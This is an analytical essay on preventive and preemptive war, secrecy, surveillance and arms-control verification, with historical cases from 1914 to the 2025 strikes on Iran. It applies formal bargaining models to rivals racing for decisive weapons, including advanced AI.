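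Defences tend to be better insurance because they can be useful even when the forecast behind them is wrong, as Britain's fighters and radar were in 1940. Intelligence can underestimate a rival as well as overestimate it. American analysts expected the Soviet atomic bomb to take ten years, but it took four. Later analysts credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of missiles it did not have.

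## Striking before the rival's advantage arrives

Arming and conceding both leave the rival free to finish its weapon. A government can try to prevent this by attacking first. Bargaining theory describes fairly exactly when it should want to, and the answer depends heavily on the losses it would suffer in the war. If those losses are low enough, even a small chance that the weapon will work can justify an attack.

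### When a coming power shift justifies attack

Fearon extends his bargaining model by letting the two sides divide the prize again every year. The rival's chance of winning a war is *p*₁ this year and *p*₂ from next year on. Each year the rival demands a share, and the other state either accepts or goes to war. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize permanently.

Payoffs here are yearly averages, weighted so that each year counts δ times as much as the year before. This year has a weight of 1 − δ, and all later years together have a weight of δ. If δ is 0.9, this year counts for 10 percent and all later years for 90 percent.

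A state that fights now gets *W* = 1 − *p*₁ − *c* a year, where *c* is the cost of the war spread over the years. If it waits, the rival can offer it at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. Next year the rival will be stronger and nobody can hold it to an earlier promise, so it will leave the state only what the state could then get by fighting, *L* = 1 − *p*₂ − *c*. Waiting is therefore worth at most (1 − δ) + δ*L*, and the state should attack if *W* is larger.

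Fearon treats the shift as certain. A government watching an unfinished weapon is usually unsure, so let *q* now stand for its estimate of the probability that the weapon will prove decisive. (In the Munich example, *q* was the probability that the rival's aims were unlimited.) If the weapon disappoints, the balance stays as it is and the state goes on getting *W*. Waiting is then worth (1 − δ) + δ[(1 − *q*)*W* + *qL*], and attacking is better when

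*q* > (1 − δ)(1 − *W*) ÷ δ(*W* − *L*)

The numerator is what the state gives up this year by fighting when it could have had the whole prize. The denominator is what it would lose in later years if the weapon worked.

Suppose the rival's chance of winning is 0.3 now and will be 0.8 if the weapon works, and δ is 0.9. If war costs 0.1 a year, the state gives up 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04, by fighting. It would lose 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, if it waited and the weapon worked. The threshold is therefore 0.04 / 0.45, or about 9 percent.

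| Cost of war, per year | Value of attacking (*W*) | What remains if the weapon works (*L*) | Attack if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 44% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | never |

When war would do it little harm, the state should attack even if it thinks the weapon will probably fail. At a *q* of 10 percent, nine out of ten such attacks would be unnecessary, but one year of good terms is worth little compared with all the years after it. American leaders could have reasoned this way in 2003, when they attacked Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed. The example assumes that the rival concedes everything this year, which makes peace more attractive. If the rival conceded only 0.8 of the prize, the threshold for attacking would fall from 9 percent to about 4 percent.

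An expensive war changes the answer so much because the harm from a bad peace stops growing once the whole prize is lost, while the cost of war can keep rising. When war costs 0.4, the formula for *L* gives −0.2, but the table shows zero because the rival can't take more than the whole prize. A state that would do worse than nothing by fighting can give up the prize and be left with nothing. Without this limit, the thresholds in the last three rows would be 16, 18 and 20 percent, and a ruinous war would seem worth fighting to stop a weapon that would probably fail.

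Nuclear war would do damage far greater than the value of most prizes, so no value of *q* justifies starting one over a disputed province. Leaders might still accept a risk of it. If a strike has a 5 percent chance of setting off a war that does damage equal to ten times the prize's value, the expected loss is half the prize's value, which puts the threshold at 44 percent. The United States ran such a risk in the Cuban missile crisis, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

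The limit at zero also assumes that a state can survive losing the prize. Patell and Guest consider governments that fear an American lead in AI would threaten their countries' existence. For them the prize is survival, so the losses from the same war are smaller relative to the prize, and the threshold for attacking falls. To avert an attack, the United States would have to bring their estimate of the danger below that lower threshold.

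### Sudden shifts and temporary delays

In the example, the rival's strength jumps in a single year. Suppose instead that war costs 0.4 and the rival's chance of winning is certain to rise by 0.05 a year for ten years. The rival ends up just as strong as in the example, but it can now prevent war by making concessions along the way. The state could get 0.3 by fighting this year and 0.25 by fighting next year. If the rival leaves it three quarters of the prize this year, waiting is worth 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25, which is also 0.3. The rival can make a slightly smaller concession the next year, and so on.

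Powell finds the same pattern in several kinds of commitment problem. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by avoiding war. A decisive capability is especially dangerous because it shifts power suddenly. Levy gives the nuclear threshold as the clearest example. Another is Russia's railway across Siberia, whose completion Japan feared in 1904 because it would let Russia send much larger forces to East Asia.

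A rising state can also protect itself by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" as an example of this. States that gained territory were expected to let their neighbours gain some too, which reduced the neighbours' reasons to attack. It is harder to see what a state could hand over to offset a secret weapon.

The thresholds in the table apply to a war that settles the balance permanently, but a strike on a weapons programme may only delay it. If the state faces the same danger once the delay ends, the threshold rises by a factor of 1/(1 − δⁿ), where *n* is the length of the delay in years. At a war cost of 0.1, a ten-year delay raises the threshold from 9 to 14 percent, and a two-year delay raises it to 47 percent. At a cost of 0.4, no belief about the weapon could justify a strike that delayed the programme by only two years. A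 government therefore needs to know how fast the rival could rebuild almost as much as whether the weapon will work.

### Preemption and reciprocal fear

A government that expects an attack within days must instead compare its loss from striking first with its expected loss from waiting. Suppose it would lose 100 if the rival struck first, 60 if it struck first itself, because the rival's surviving forces would hit back, and nothing if neither side attacked. If the government puts the chance of being struck at *r*, waiting has an expected loss of 100*r*, so it should attack once *r* is above 60 percent. If its first strike would destroy most of the rival's forces and reduce its own loss to 20, it should attack once *r* is above 20 percent.

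The rival is also weighing whether to strike first. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this could make a small danger grow, as each side came to fear that the other would attack out of fear. He called this a "multiplier" effect and looked for a model in which two rational players would fall victim to it.

Suppose two governments each see a 30 percent chance that the other has already decided to attack for reasons of its own. Neither knows how bad striking first would be for the other, but on a scale where being struck is 100, each thinks any figure from 20 to 120 is equally likely. (A leader with a figure above 100 would rather be struck than start the war.) A government that puts the danger at 30 percent will attack out of fear if its figure is below 30, and there is a 10 percent chance of that. Applying this to the 70 percent of cases in which the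 rival has not already decided to attack raises the danger to 37 percent. At 37 percent, a government with a figure of 35 would attack too, so the danger keeps rising until it settles at about 53 percent. Two governments with figures of 50 would have waited at 30 percent, but both will attack at 53.

If the initial danger is only 10 percent, it doesn't grow, because neither side thinks the other's cost could be below 20. This fits Powell's earlier objection, reported by Fearon, that no such spiral exists between rational adversaries. Fearon adds that if each side wants to attack only when the other does, they have a coordination problem, which two governments that can talk to each other should be able to solve. But talking may not remove the original 30 percent danger from which the fear grows in the example, because a government planning a surprise attack would offer the same reassurances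 as a peaceful one.

In Fearon's own model, preemptive war can occur without a spiral. Suppose a state has a 0.7 chance of winning if it attacks first and a 0.4 chance if its rival does. If the two sides' war costs total less than the 0.3 gap, every division of the prize leaves at least one of them better off launching a surprise attack. This applies only when striking first improves the attacker's odds. Some new weapons may instead make a stalemate less likely and both total victory and total defeat more likely. Fearon points out that this can make war more frightening to both sides and so less likely.

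Powell treats preemption as another power shift, though a much faster one. When a government decides to keep negotiating, its prospects worsen immediately because its rival gains the chance to strike first.

In the late 1950s American strategists concluded that the best protection against a first strike was a secure ability to retaliate, with missiles in silos and on submarines. If neither side can destroy the other's retaliatory forces, striking first is about as damaging to a country as being struck, so the probability of being attacked that would justify striking first rises towards 100 percent.

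### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that fear of decline causes major wars, and that the states most likely to start them are great powers that are still strong militarily but expect a deep and lasting decline. He thinks the danger is greatest when there are only two great powers. When there are several, a declining state can more easily find allies, and it has to worry that a costly war will leave it exposed to the others.

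Germany in 1914 is a central case for this argument. According to Levy, German generals were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they could not beat Russia and France together. In principle, Russia could have promised not to use its growing strength against Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, in the Balkans. Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

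Scholars disagree about how much this fear contributed to the war. Levy, following the historian Fritz Fischer, writes that German leaders wanted war and let Russia mobilize first to shift the blame. According to Fearon, they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. He thinks that fear of Russia made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but that other causes also contributed.

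Copeland also uses his theory to explain Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. Trade restrictions were about to cut Japan off from resources it badly needed, and its leaders expected economic and military decline. They attacked a country with a much larger economy, which states in their position rarely do. Levy suggests that psychology may help explain the decision, because people tend to take larger risks when they expect to lose whatever they do.

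German leaders feared Russia's future army, and Japanese leaders feared a shortage of resources. Neither government was trying to stop a single decisive weapon, so these cases support Copeland's claim about decline in general better than they support a prediction that governments will attack to stop a new technology.

### Britain and France in 1936

In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, which the peace treaties had closed to the German army. With hindsight this was a good time to fight, since German rearmament was far from complete. But Ripsman and Levy argue that British leaders were already trying to delay war so that Britain could rearm. In the model's terms, they thought *p*₁ was high and expected *p*₂ to be lower, which is a reason to wait.

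They were partly wrong about *p*₁, since a month later the Luftwaffe's own staff judged their force inferior to the French one. A government that wrongly believes its rival already has a decisive capability may therefore miss a real opportunity.

French leaders did not want to act without Britain. Levy also reports the political scientist Scott Silverstone's explanation that British leaders doubted an attack would solve the problem and feared it would lead to an unstable settlement that few people would regard as legitimate. Both governments also worried that a preventive war would divide their own publics. Levy finds Silverstone's argument important but thinks it needs more testing.

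### American debates about the Soviet Union and China

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and some Americans wanted to use that advantage before it disappeared. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to secure peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech. A week later the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, who had talked about bombing Soviet atomic sites.

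In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower privately worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might eventually force Americans to ask whether they had a duty to future generations to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". By early 1955 his official policy ruled out preventive war.

The American monopoly on the bomb did not guarantee victory without heavy losses. In 1948 the United States had only about fifty atomic bombs, and planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe whatever those bombs did to Soviet cities. By the time the United States had enough weapons to destroy the Soviet Union, Soviet bombers could do terrible damage in return. The United States therefore had at most a short period in which it could have attacked effectively without heavy losses to itself or its allies.

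China looked like an easier target in 1963. It had no nuclear weapons and had fallen out with its Soviet ally. Kennedy's officials studied air strikes and sabotage, and in July his envoy Averell Harriman sounded out Khrushchev in Moscow about acting together, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study then concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the military balance too little to justify the risks of attack. American forces would still be far stronger, and a strike might miss facilities that intelligence had not found.

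In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China tested one on 16 October and kept its nuclear force small for decades. The State Department's analysts had estimated *q* more carefully than most governments do, by asking what a bomb would let China do. Their estimate was right, although nobody could have been sure of that in 1964.

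### Strikes on Osirak and Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Conditions favoured a strike because the target was a single visible building, Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and its army was busy fighting Iran. If the model's cost of war is very low, as it was here, even a small chance of an Iraqi bomb would justify the attack.

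The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack on the Osirak reactor. Saddam Hussein responded by expanding a secret programme to enrich uranium, and outsiders learned its size only after the 1991 Gulf War. The strike's defenders say that it closed off the quickest route to a bomb. Its critics answer that the reactor was under inspection and poorly suited to making bomb material, and that the attack made Saddam more determined. The bombing destroyed the reactor but may have delayed Iraq's progress towards a bomb very little.

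Israel faced a larger and better-protected programme in Iran. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the roughly 90 percent that weapons designers prefer. Israel attacked nuclear sites, commanders and scientists on 13 June. On 22 June American bombers dropped their heaviest bunker-penetrating bombs on the underground plant at Fordow and the enrichment site at Natanz, and American cruise missiles hit Isfahan.

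Israel's attack on Iran was preventive because it was mainly meant to stop a future capability, though Israeli officials called it preemptive. They said that Iran was moving quickly towards a nuclear weapon. In March the US director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building one and that its supreme leader had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. The two governments broadly agreed about the uranium but disagreed about what Iran's leaders had decided to do with it, which is much harder to observe.

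After the strikes, American officials disagreed about how much time they had gained. President Trump said the bombs had "obliterated" the sites. The Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated a delay of a few months in a preliminary report, while the director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild. The Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. In the example above, the threshold is 47 percent for a two-year delay and 14 percent for a ten-year one, so this was a dispute about whether the attack had been worthwhile.

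Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and a smaller number at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire began on 24 June. This was far less than the regional war that opponents of a strike had feared. But Iran also suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, who by the end of the year still could not verify where the enriched uranium was. The strikes damaged the programme but left other governments knowing less about what remained of it, which would make *q* harder to estimate for anyone considering another attack.

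### Why preemptive wars are rare

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found that three began because one side expected an imminent attack: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He argues that leaders usually hesitate to strike first because they would look like aggressors and lose support from allies and the public.

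Even the First World War is a doubtful example of a war caused by the advantage of moving first. As Fearon notes, the European powers had been at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. Their leaders became concerned with the military advantage of moving first only late in the crisis, and they still saw political disadvantages in doing so.

Reiter's count leaves out crises that could have led to preemption but didn't. The closest case began in 1981, when the KGB and Soviet military intelligence started a worldwide watch for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. Officers in foreign capitals counted lit windows at defence ministries at night and looked for unusual activity at blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that Moscow had asked for alarming signs, so his colleagues reported ones they did not believe in. Their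 reports gave Moscow more reason to worry.

In November 1983 NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. An American intelligence review in 1990 took the Soviet fear of an attack seriously, but some historians doubt that the top leaders ever expected one. Either way, the leaders had good reason to wait. American submarines would have survived any Soviet first strike, so striking would have led to the nuclear attack it was meant to prevent.

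### Why fear of a power shift rarely leads to war

Preventive motives are more common than preemptive ones. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Levy finds preventive reasoning in many decisions for war but knows of no case in which it would have been enough by itself to cause war.

Taylor and Levy both start from wars, so they can't show how often a power shift leads to one. That would also require counting the shifts that ended peacefully, such as the United States overtaking Britain at the end of the nineteenth century. Nobody has a complete list of these, partly because a government that considers an attack and decides against it has little reason to say so publicly. The American debates over the Soviet Union and China suggest that power shifts lead to war much less often than a list of wars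 would imply.

Bismarck, the German chancellor, compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". In the cases above, leaders held back most consistently when they doubted that an attack would solve the problem, as British ministers did in 1936 and American officials did in 1964. Fear of retaliation became a stronger reason as the rival's forces grew. The two reasons reinforce each other, because a government that doubts its first strike will destroy everything also has to worry about how the rival will use the forces that survive.

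Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion about AI that can match people at most tasks. They think a preventive war over such AI is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on it than to stop a rival from getting one. One possible reason, based on the model, is that a state that already has a decisive capability can expect good odds and light losses in a war, and it would lose both advantages if its rival caught up.

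Public opinion has a less predictable effect. Levy notes that a leader who starts a war suffers the political damage from it, while the consequences of waiting may fall on a successor. Elected leaders are particularly likely to lose office after a defeat, which gives them another reason to wait. But Powell shows that if winning a war would improve a leader's chances of staying in power, the leader may prefer to fight even when the country as a whole would do better with a settlement. American attitudes have also changed, from the official rejection of preventive war in the 1950s to broad support for the invasion of Iraq.

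Finally, leaders waited because they thought the danger might pass or that they could meet it another way. Britain expected to catch up with Germany, and the United States expected to deter China. Before Israel went to war with Egypt in 1956, it had less hope of finding an alternative. Egypt had bought a large quantity of arms from Czechoslovakia in 1955. According to Levy, Israeli leaders already thought another war with Egypt was inevitable, and their failure to get arms from France or the United States strengthened the case for attacking.

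## How secrecy changes each response

A government that wants to know whether its rival will get a decisive weapon must rely on evidence that the rival largely controls. The rival may hide the programme itself, as Iraq did with its uranium enrichment in the 1980s. Or it may admit to the programme but hide how far it has got. In the late 1950s, outsiders knew that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles, but not how many it had.

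A rival may also hide what its weapons would do in a war. Soviet naval officers in the 1960s knew that the Americans were hunting their missile submarines, but not how often the Americans found them. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* argues that the United States became so good at tracking submarines and mobile missiles that these forces were less safe than most analysts believed. Such secrets are hard to uncover because a satellite can count submarines in port but can't show whether an enemy could find them at sea. Sometimes even the rival doesn't know what its weapons would do. In 1939 the Luftwaffe's commanders disagreed about what their bombers could do to London, so Germany could not have given Britain a reliable answer even if it had wanted to.

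### Revealing, hiding and bluffing

A state can't use a secret weapon to gain concessions from a rival that doesn't know about it, though the weapon can still help to win a war. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the term "clandestine capabilities" for weapons that, unlike most, may not work once the enemy learns about them. American leaders kept their success in tracking Soviet submarines secret because they feared the Soviets would find a countermeasure, such as quieter submarines. A spy ring then gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost.

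Suppose a secret capability would be worth 20 to its owner in a war, and revealing it would win concessions worth 5. If the rival is sure to find a countermeasure once the capability is revealed, the owner's expected loss from revealing it is 20 multiplied by the probability of war. That loss is 2 if the chance of war is 10 percent, so the owner should reveal the capability, but it is 10 if the chance is 50 percent, so the owner should hide it. If the rival has only a 40 percent chance of finding a countermeasure, the expected loss at a 50 percent chance of war falls to 4, and revealing is better again.

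Green and Long recommend looking at how easily the rival could respond and whether the capability is unique, since a state with a substitute loses less if the rival counters it. They give an American example of each choice:

- According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s, CANOPY WING, to disrupt Soviet military command. It seemed easy to counter and would have been very valuable in a war, so the Americans kept quiet about it.
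- In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about it. The method was not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their communications.

A later article, *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2019), applies this reasoning to long peacetime rivalries. Holmes (2020) explains in *Article Review 145* that earlier scholars had concentrated on crises and wars, when secrecy is most valuable. In peacetime a government also wants to impress allies and voters, so it has more to gain from revealing a capability.

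A government can sometimes reveal what a weapon does but hide how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were real while apparently feeding them false technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Green and Long think this mix of disclosure and deception may have strengthened deterrence, though the lack of a known countermeasure shows only that the secret held. Disclosure can also make a rival waste money. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes provoking competitors into spending on defences against a capability they only partly understand. War on the Rocks cites the unveiling of the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft as a successful use of this approach against the Soviet Union.

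Secrecy can also mislead the government that practises it. Many participants in classified American war games don't have clearance for the most secret programmes, and one designer told Green and Long that weapons from these programmes appear in the games as "magic pixie dust". If advisers don't know about an advantage their own side has, a cabinet could concede too much. Holmes adds that crews who never practise with a hidden weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly in war.

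Bluffing exploits the same gap between what a state has and what others can check, and it doesn't require a lie. Holmes, drawing on the strategist Edward Luttwak, describes how Soviet designers crowded missiles, guns and antennae onto the decks of their warships, in plain view. American ships looked weaker because they carried their better missiles inside their hulls. A foreign minister watching both fleets could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the Soviet ships were stronger.

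A bluffer can't control how its rival will respond. Hitler's 1935 claim of air parity made Britain arm faster, and the reputation of his bombers later encouraged Britain to concede. The safest time to claim a decisive capability is probably when the rival thinks it is too late to attack or catch up. A state that really is building such a weapon has a similar reason to hide the work until it is finished.

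### How reassuring it is to find nothing

Suppose a government believes there is a 30 percent chance that a rival is secretly building a decisive weapon. Its surveillance detects a real programme 60 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. The government looks and finds nothing.

If 30 of 100 rivals like this one are building the weapon and surveillance catches 18 of them, the other 12 are among the 82 rivals where surveillance finds nothing. The chance that any one of those 82 has a programme is therefore 12 in 82, or about 15 percent. If surveillance caught 90 percent of programmes, it would miss only 3, and the chance would fall to 3 in 73, or about 4 percent.

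In the earlier example where losses from war were small, a state did better to attack if it put the danger above 9 percent. The government with weaker surveillance should therefore attack even though it has found no evidence against its rival, while the one with better surveillance should wait. The first government would have to detect about 77 percent of programmes before finding nothing would lower its estimate of the danger below the threshold. If the losses from war were large enough to raise the threshold to 26 percent, both governments should wait.

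The result also depends on how suspicious the government was beforehand:

| Chance of catching a real programme | Remaining suspicion, starting from 30% | Remaining suspicion, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 60% |
| 60% | 15% | 38% |
| 90% | 4% | 13% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

A government that begins at 60 percent should still attack after a search that would have caught nine programmes in ten.

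Searching again helps if the two searches can fail for different reasons. Two independent searches that each detect 60 percent of programmes would together detect 84 percent, so if both found nothing, a 30 percent suspicion would fall to about 6 percent. But if the rival has put its laboratory under a mountain, a second satellite pass will probably miss it for the same reason as the first.

The government also has to estimate how good its surveillance is, and past deception affects that estimate. If it believes it detects 90 percent of programmes and then learns that it detects only 60 percent, its estimate of the chance that the rival has a hidden programme rises from 4 percent to 15 percent, even though the rival has done nothing new.

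### Hidden arming and preventive war

The example takes the 30 percent as given, but a rival's decision to build depends partly on whether it expects to get caught. Debs and Monteiro (2014) put that decision at the centre of their model in *Known Unknowns*. They point out that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make, whereas theorists had often attributed large shifts to economic growth outside the state's control.

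In one model, a state decides whether to invest in weapons that would make it stronger later. Its opponent sees this decision imperfectly and then decides whether to attack before the weapons are ready. If the opponent could see the decision perfectly, there would be peace, because the state would know that any attempt to build the weapons would bring an attack. If the investment might escape notice, the state may try to finish in secret and present its new strength as a fait accompli. Its opponent knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is building the weapons.

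Suppose, in a simplified version with invented numbers, that a finished weapon adds 10 to the rival's payoff, building it subtracts 1, and being attacked subtracts 3. The opponent initially plans to attack only if it catches the rival building the weapon.

If surveillance catches 90 percent of programmes, the rival has a 10 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 90 percent chance of losing 3. Including the cost of the programme, it expects to lose 2.7 by building, so it doesn't build, and the opponent has no reason to attack.

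If surveillance catches only 60 percent, building has an expected gain of 4 − 1.8 − 1, or 1.2, so the rival should build. But an opponent that expects this should attack even if it finds nothing, and if the rival is certain to be attacked, building is a waste. The outcome is stable only if both sides are unpredictable. With a 9 percent threshold, the rival builds about 20 percent of the time. When the opponent finds nothing, it attacks about 55 percent of the time, and about 91 percent of those attacks hit a rival that isn't building.

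That last figure follows from the threshold. The opponent hesitates only when the chance of a hidden programme is exactly 9 percent, which means the rival has no programme 91 percent of the time. If attacking brought smaller losses or became more effective, the threshold would fall and a larger share of attacks would be mistaken. Debs and Monteiro likewise find that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming.

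States have tried to present their rivals with a fait accompli. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, planning to announce them once they were in place. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, before all the missiles were ready, and Kennedy's advisers seriously considered bombing them. Syria secretly built a nuclear reactor in its eastern desert, and Israel destroyed it in September 2007 after discovering what it was. Israel did not publicly admit to the raid until 2018, partly because silence made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

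In both cases, the secret programme was real and surveillance detected it. The cases support the claim that secrecy tempts states to arm, but not the more surprising claim that a state will attack without good evidence. Debs and Monteiro use Iraq to support that second claim.

### Iraq in 2003

The American invasion of Iraq fits the model in several ways. American leaders expected a quick victory at low cost, which would have lowered their threshold for attack. They also had reason to doubt their surveillance. Inspectors had missed Iraq's enrichment programme before 1991, and UN inspectors were out of the country between December 1998 and November 2002. In October 2002 President Bush said the United States could not wait for final proof, because it might come in the form of a mushroom cloud. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in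 1991 and had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons.

The return of the inspectors is harder to fit into the model. By 7 March 2003 they had carried out more than 200 nuclear inspections, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. This should have lowered American suspicion considerably, but the invasion began less than two weeks later. Perhaps officials thought that Iraq could hide a programme even with inspectors in the country. Or perhaps the decision did not depend on the chance of a nuclear programme. Removing Saddam Hussein had been official American policy since 1998, and some officials hoped that a new government in Baghdad would change politics across the region.

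American officials also thought they had positive evidence, because Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes that the CIA believed were for enriching uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were for artillery rockets. So the invasion resulted partly from evidence the government misread, as well as evidence it couldn't get. The example above assumes that surveillance never raises a false alarm. If it caught 60 percent of real programmes but also raised an alarm about one in five rivals that had no programme, an alarm would imply only a 56 percent chance that the programme existed.

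Saddam might have done more to prove that he had no weapons of mass destruction, but he also had to worry about Iran. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had feared Iran more than the United States and had not wanted it to see how weak Iraq was. Disclosing everything to reassure the United States would also have revealed that weakness to Iran.

### When information makes a race more dangerous

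In two models of technology races, openness can increase the danger, although these examples suggest that it keeps the peace. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, though they think the model also applies to other races in which coming first is a large advantage.

Each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

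A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows them all. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for a race between two teams:

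| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows anything | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether it is behind, so it has no special reason to gamble. If it knows only its own capability, it will gamble when that capability is low. If every team's capability is public, the leader's choice depends on its gap over the runner-up. The leader must be just fast enough that the runner-up would rather lose than take the risks needed to overtake it. It can therefore choose a safety level equal to the gap divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster.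 If enmity falls to 0.5, the runner-up minds losing less, and the leader can double its safety level to 0.6.

Complete ignorance is always the safest situation in this model, but it is an odd one for a government. Armstrong and colleagues argued that it roughly described AI research in 2013, because researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be. When teams already know their own capabilities, sharing that information lowers the risk in the table if enmity and the maximum capability are both low, but raises it if the maximum capability is high.

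Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out lying, spying and attack. Every team's information is correct, so none can race against a programme that doesn't exist. The teams also can't make an agreement about their safety levels, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy could hinder such an agreement by making trust harder to build.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to put a dangerous military technology into use, where a disaster would harm all of them. It compares unknown, private and public information about capabilities. It also varies how much a lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning, rather than assuming that the highest score always wins. In what it calls a more decisive race, a small lead improves that chance more. A state will be much more tempted to cut a few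 precautions if doing so would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 95 percent than if the chance would rise only to 55 percent. The paper accordingly finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

In the model, revealing capabilities also has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close may take more risks to get ahead. A government can't know in advance which effect it will get, because that depends on information it has not yet seen. The model's main limitation here is that less competition doesn't necessarily mean less risk of attack. A state that learns it is hopelessly behind has less reason to race, but it may have more reason to attack before the leader finishes.

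### Why inspections are hard to agree on

Two rivals could in principle escape these problems by agreeing to limit their weapons and letting each other verify compliance. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that verification is the main obstacle. Katzke and Futerman explain in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that inspectors looking for one kind of weapon may also learn about others that the state is allowed to have. A state that gives inspectors little access will make its rival suspect cheating, but giving them too much makes the state easier to attack. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off, and they think many states would rather pay for an arms race than accept the exposure.

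With the earlier numbers, a moderately thorough inspection could be worse for the inspected state than none. Suppose the opponent starts with a 30 percent suspicion and its surveillance catches 60 percent of programmes. It finds nothing, so its suspicion falls to 15 percent. War would do it serious harm, so its threshold for attacking is 26 percent, and it waits. Now suppose inspectors raise the chance of detection to 70 percent and again find nothing. Suspicion falls to 11 percent. But the inspectors have also learned where the air defences and command posts are, so war would do the opponent less harm and its threshold falls to 9 percent. The opponent is less suspicious than before but should now attack. If the inspectors had raised detection to 90 percent, suspicion would have fallen to 4 percent and the inspected state would have been safe.

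Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. In the 1990s Saddam's government obstructed UN inspectors, partly because it suspected them of helping foreign governments to target the regime. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. In December 1998, after the inspectors left, American and British aircraft bombed some of those services' buildings. Obstruction may therefore have protected the regime for a while, but it also helped convince American leaders that Iraq had something to hide.

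The theory is hard to test because a state that fears exposure and a state that wants to cheat will both turn inspectors away. Even with internal documents, researchers may not be able to separate the two motives, since the same officials can have both.

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Katzke and Futerman report work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on technologies with both civilian and military uses. Inspectors need more access if the two uses look alike, and they see more secrets if the technology is spread throughout the armed forces and the economy. Bombers between the wars were a difficult case because airliners could be converted to drop bombs, so a thorough inspection would have had to include civil aviation. Missile silos were easier because they had no civilian use and each superpower could count the other's from space.

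### Effects on concession, racing and attack

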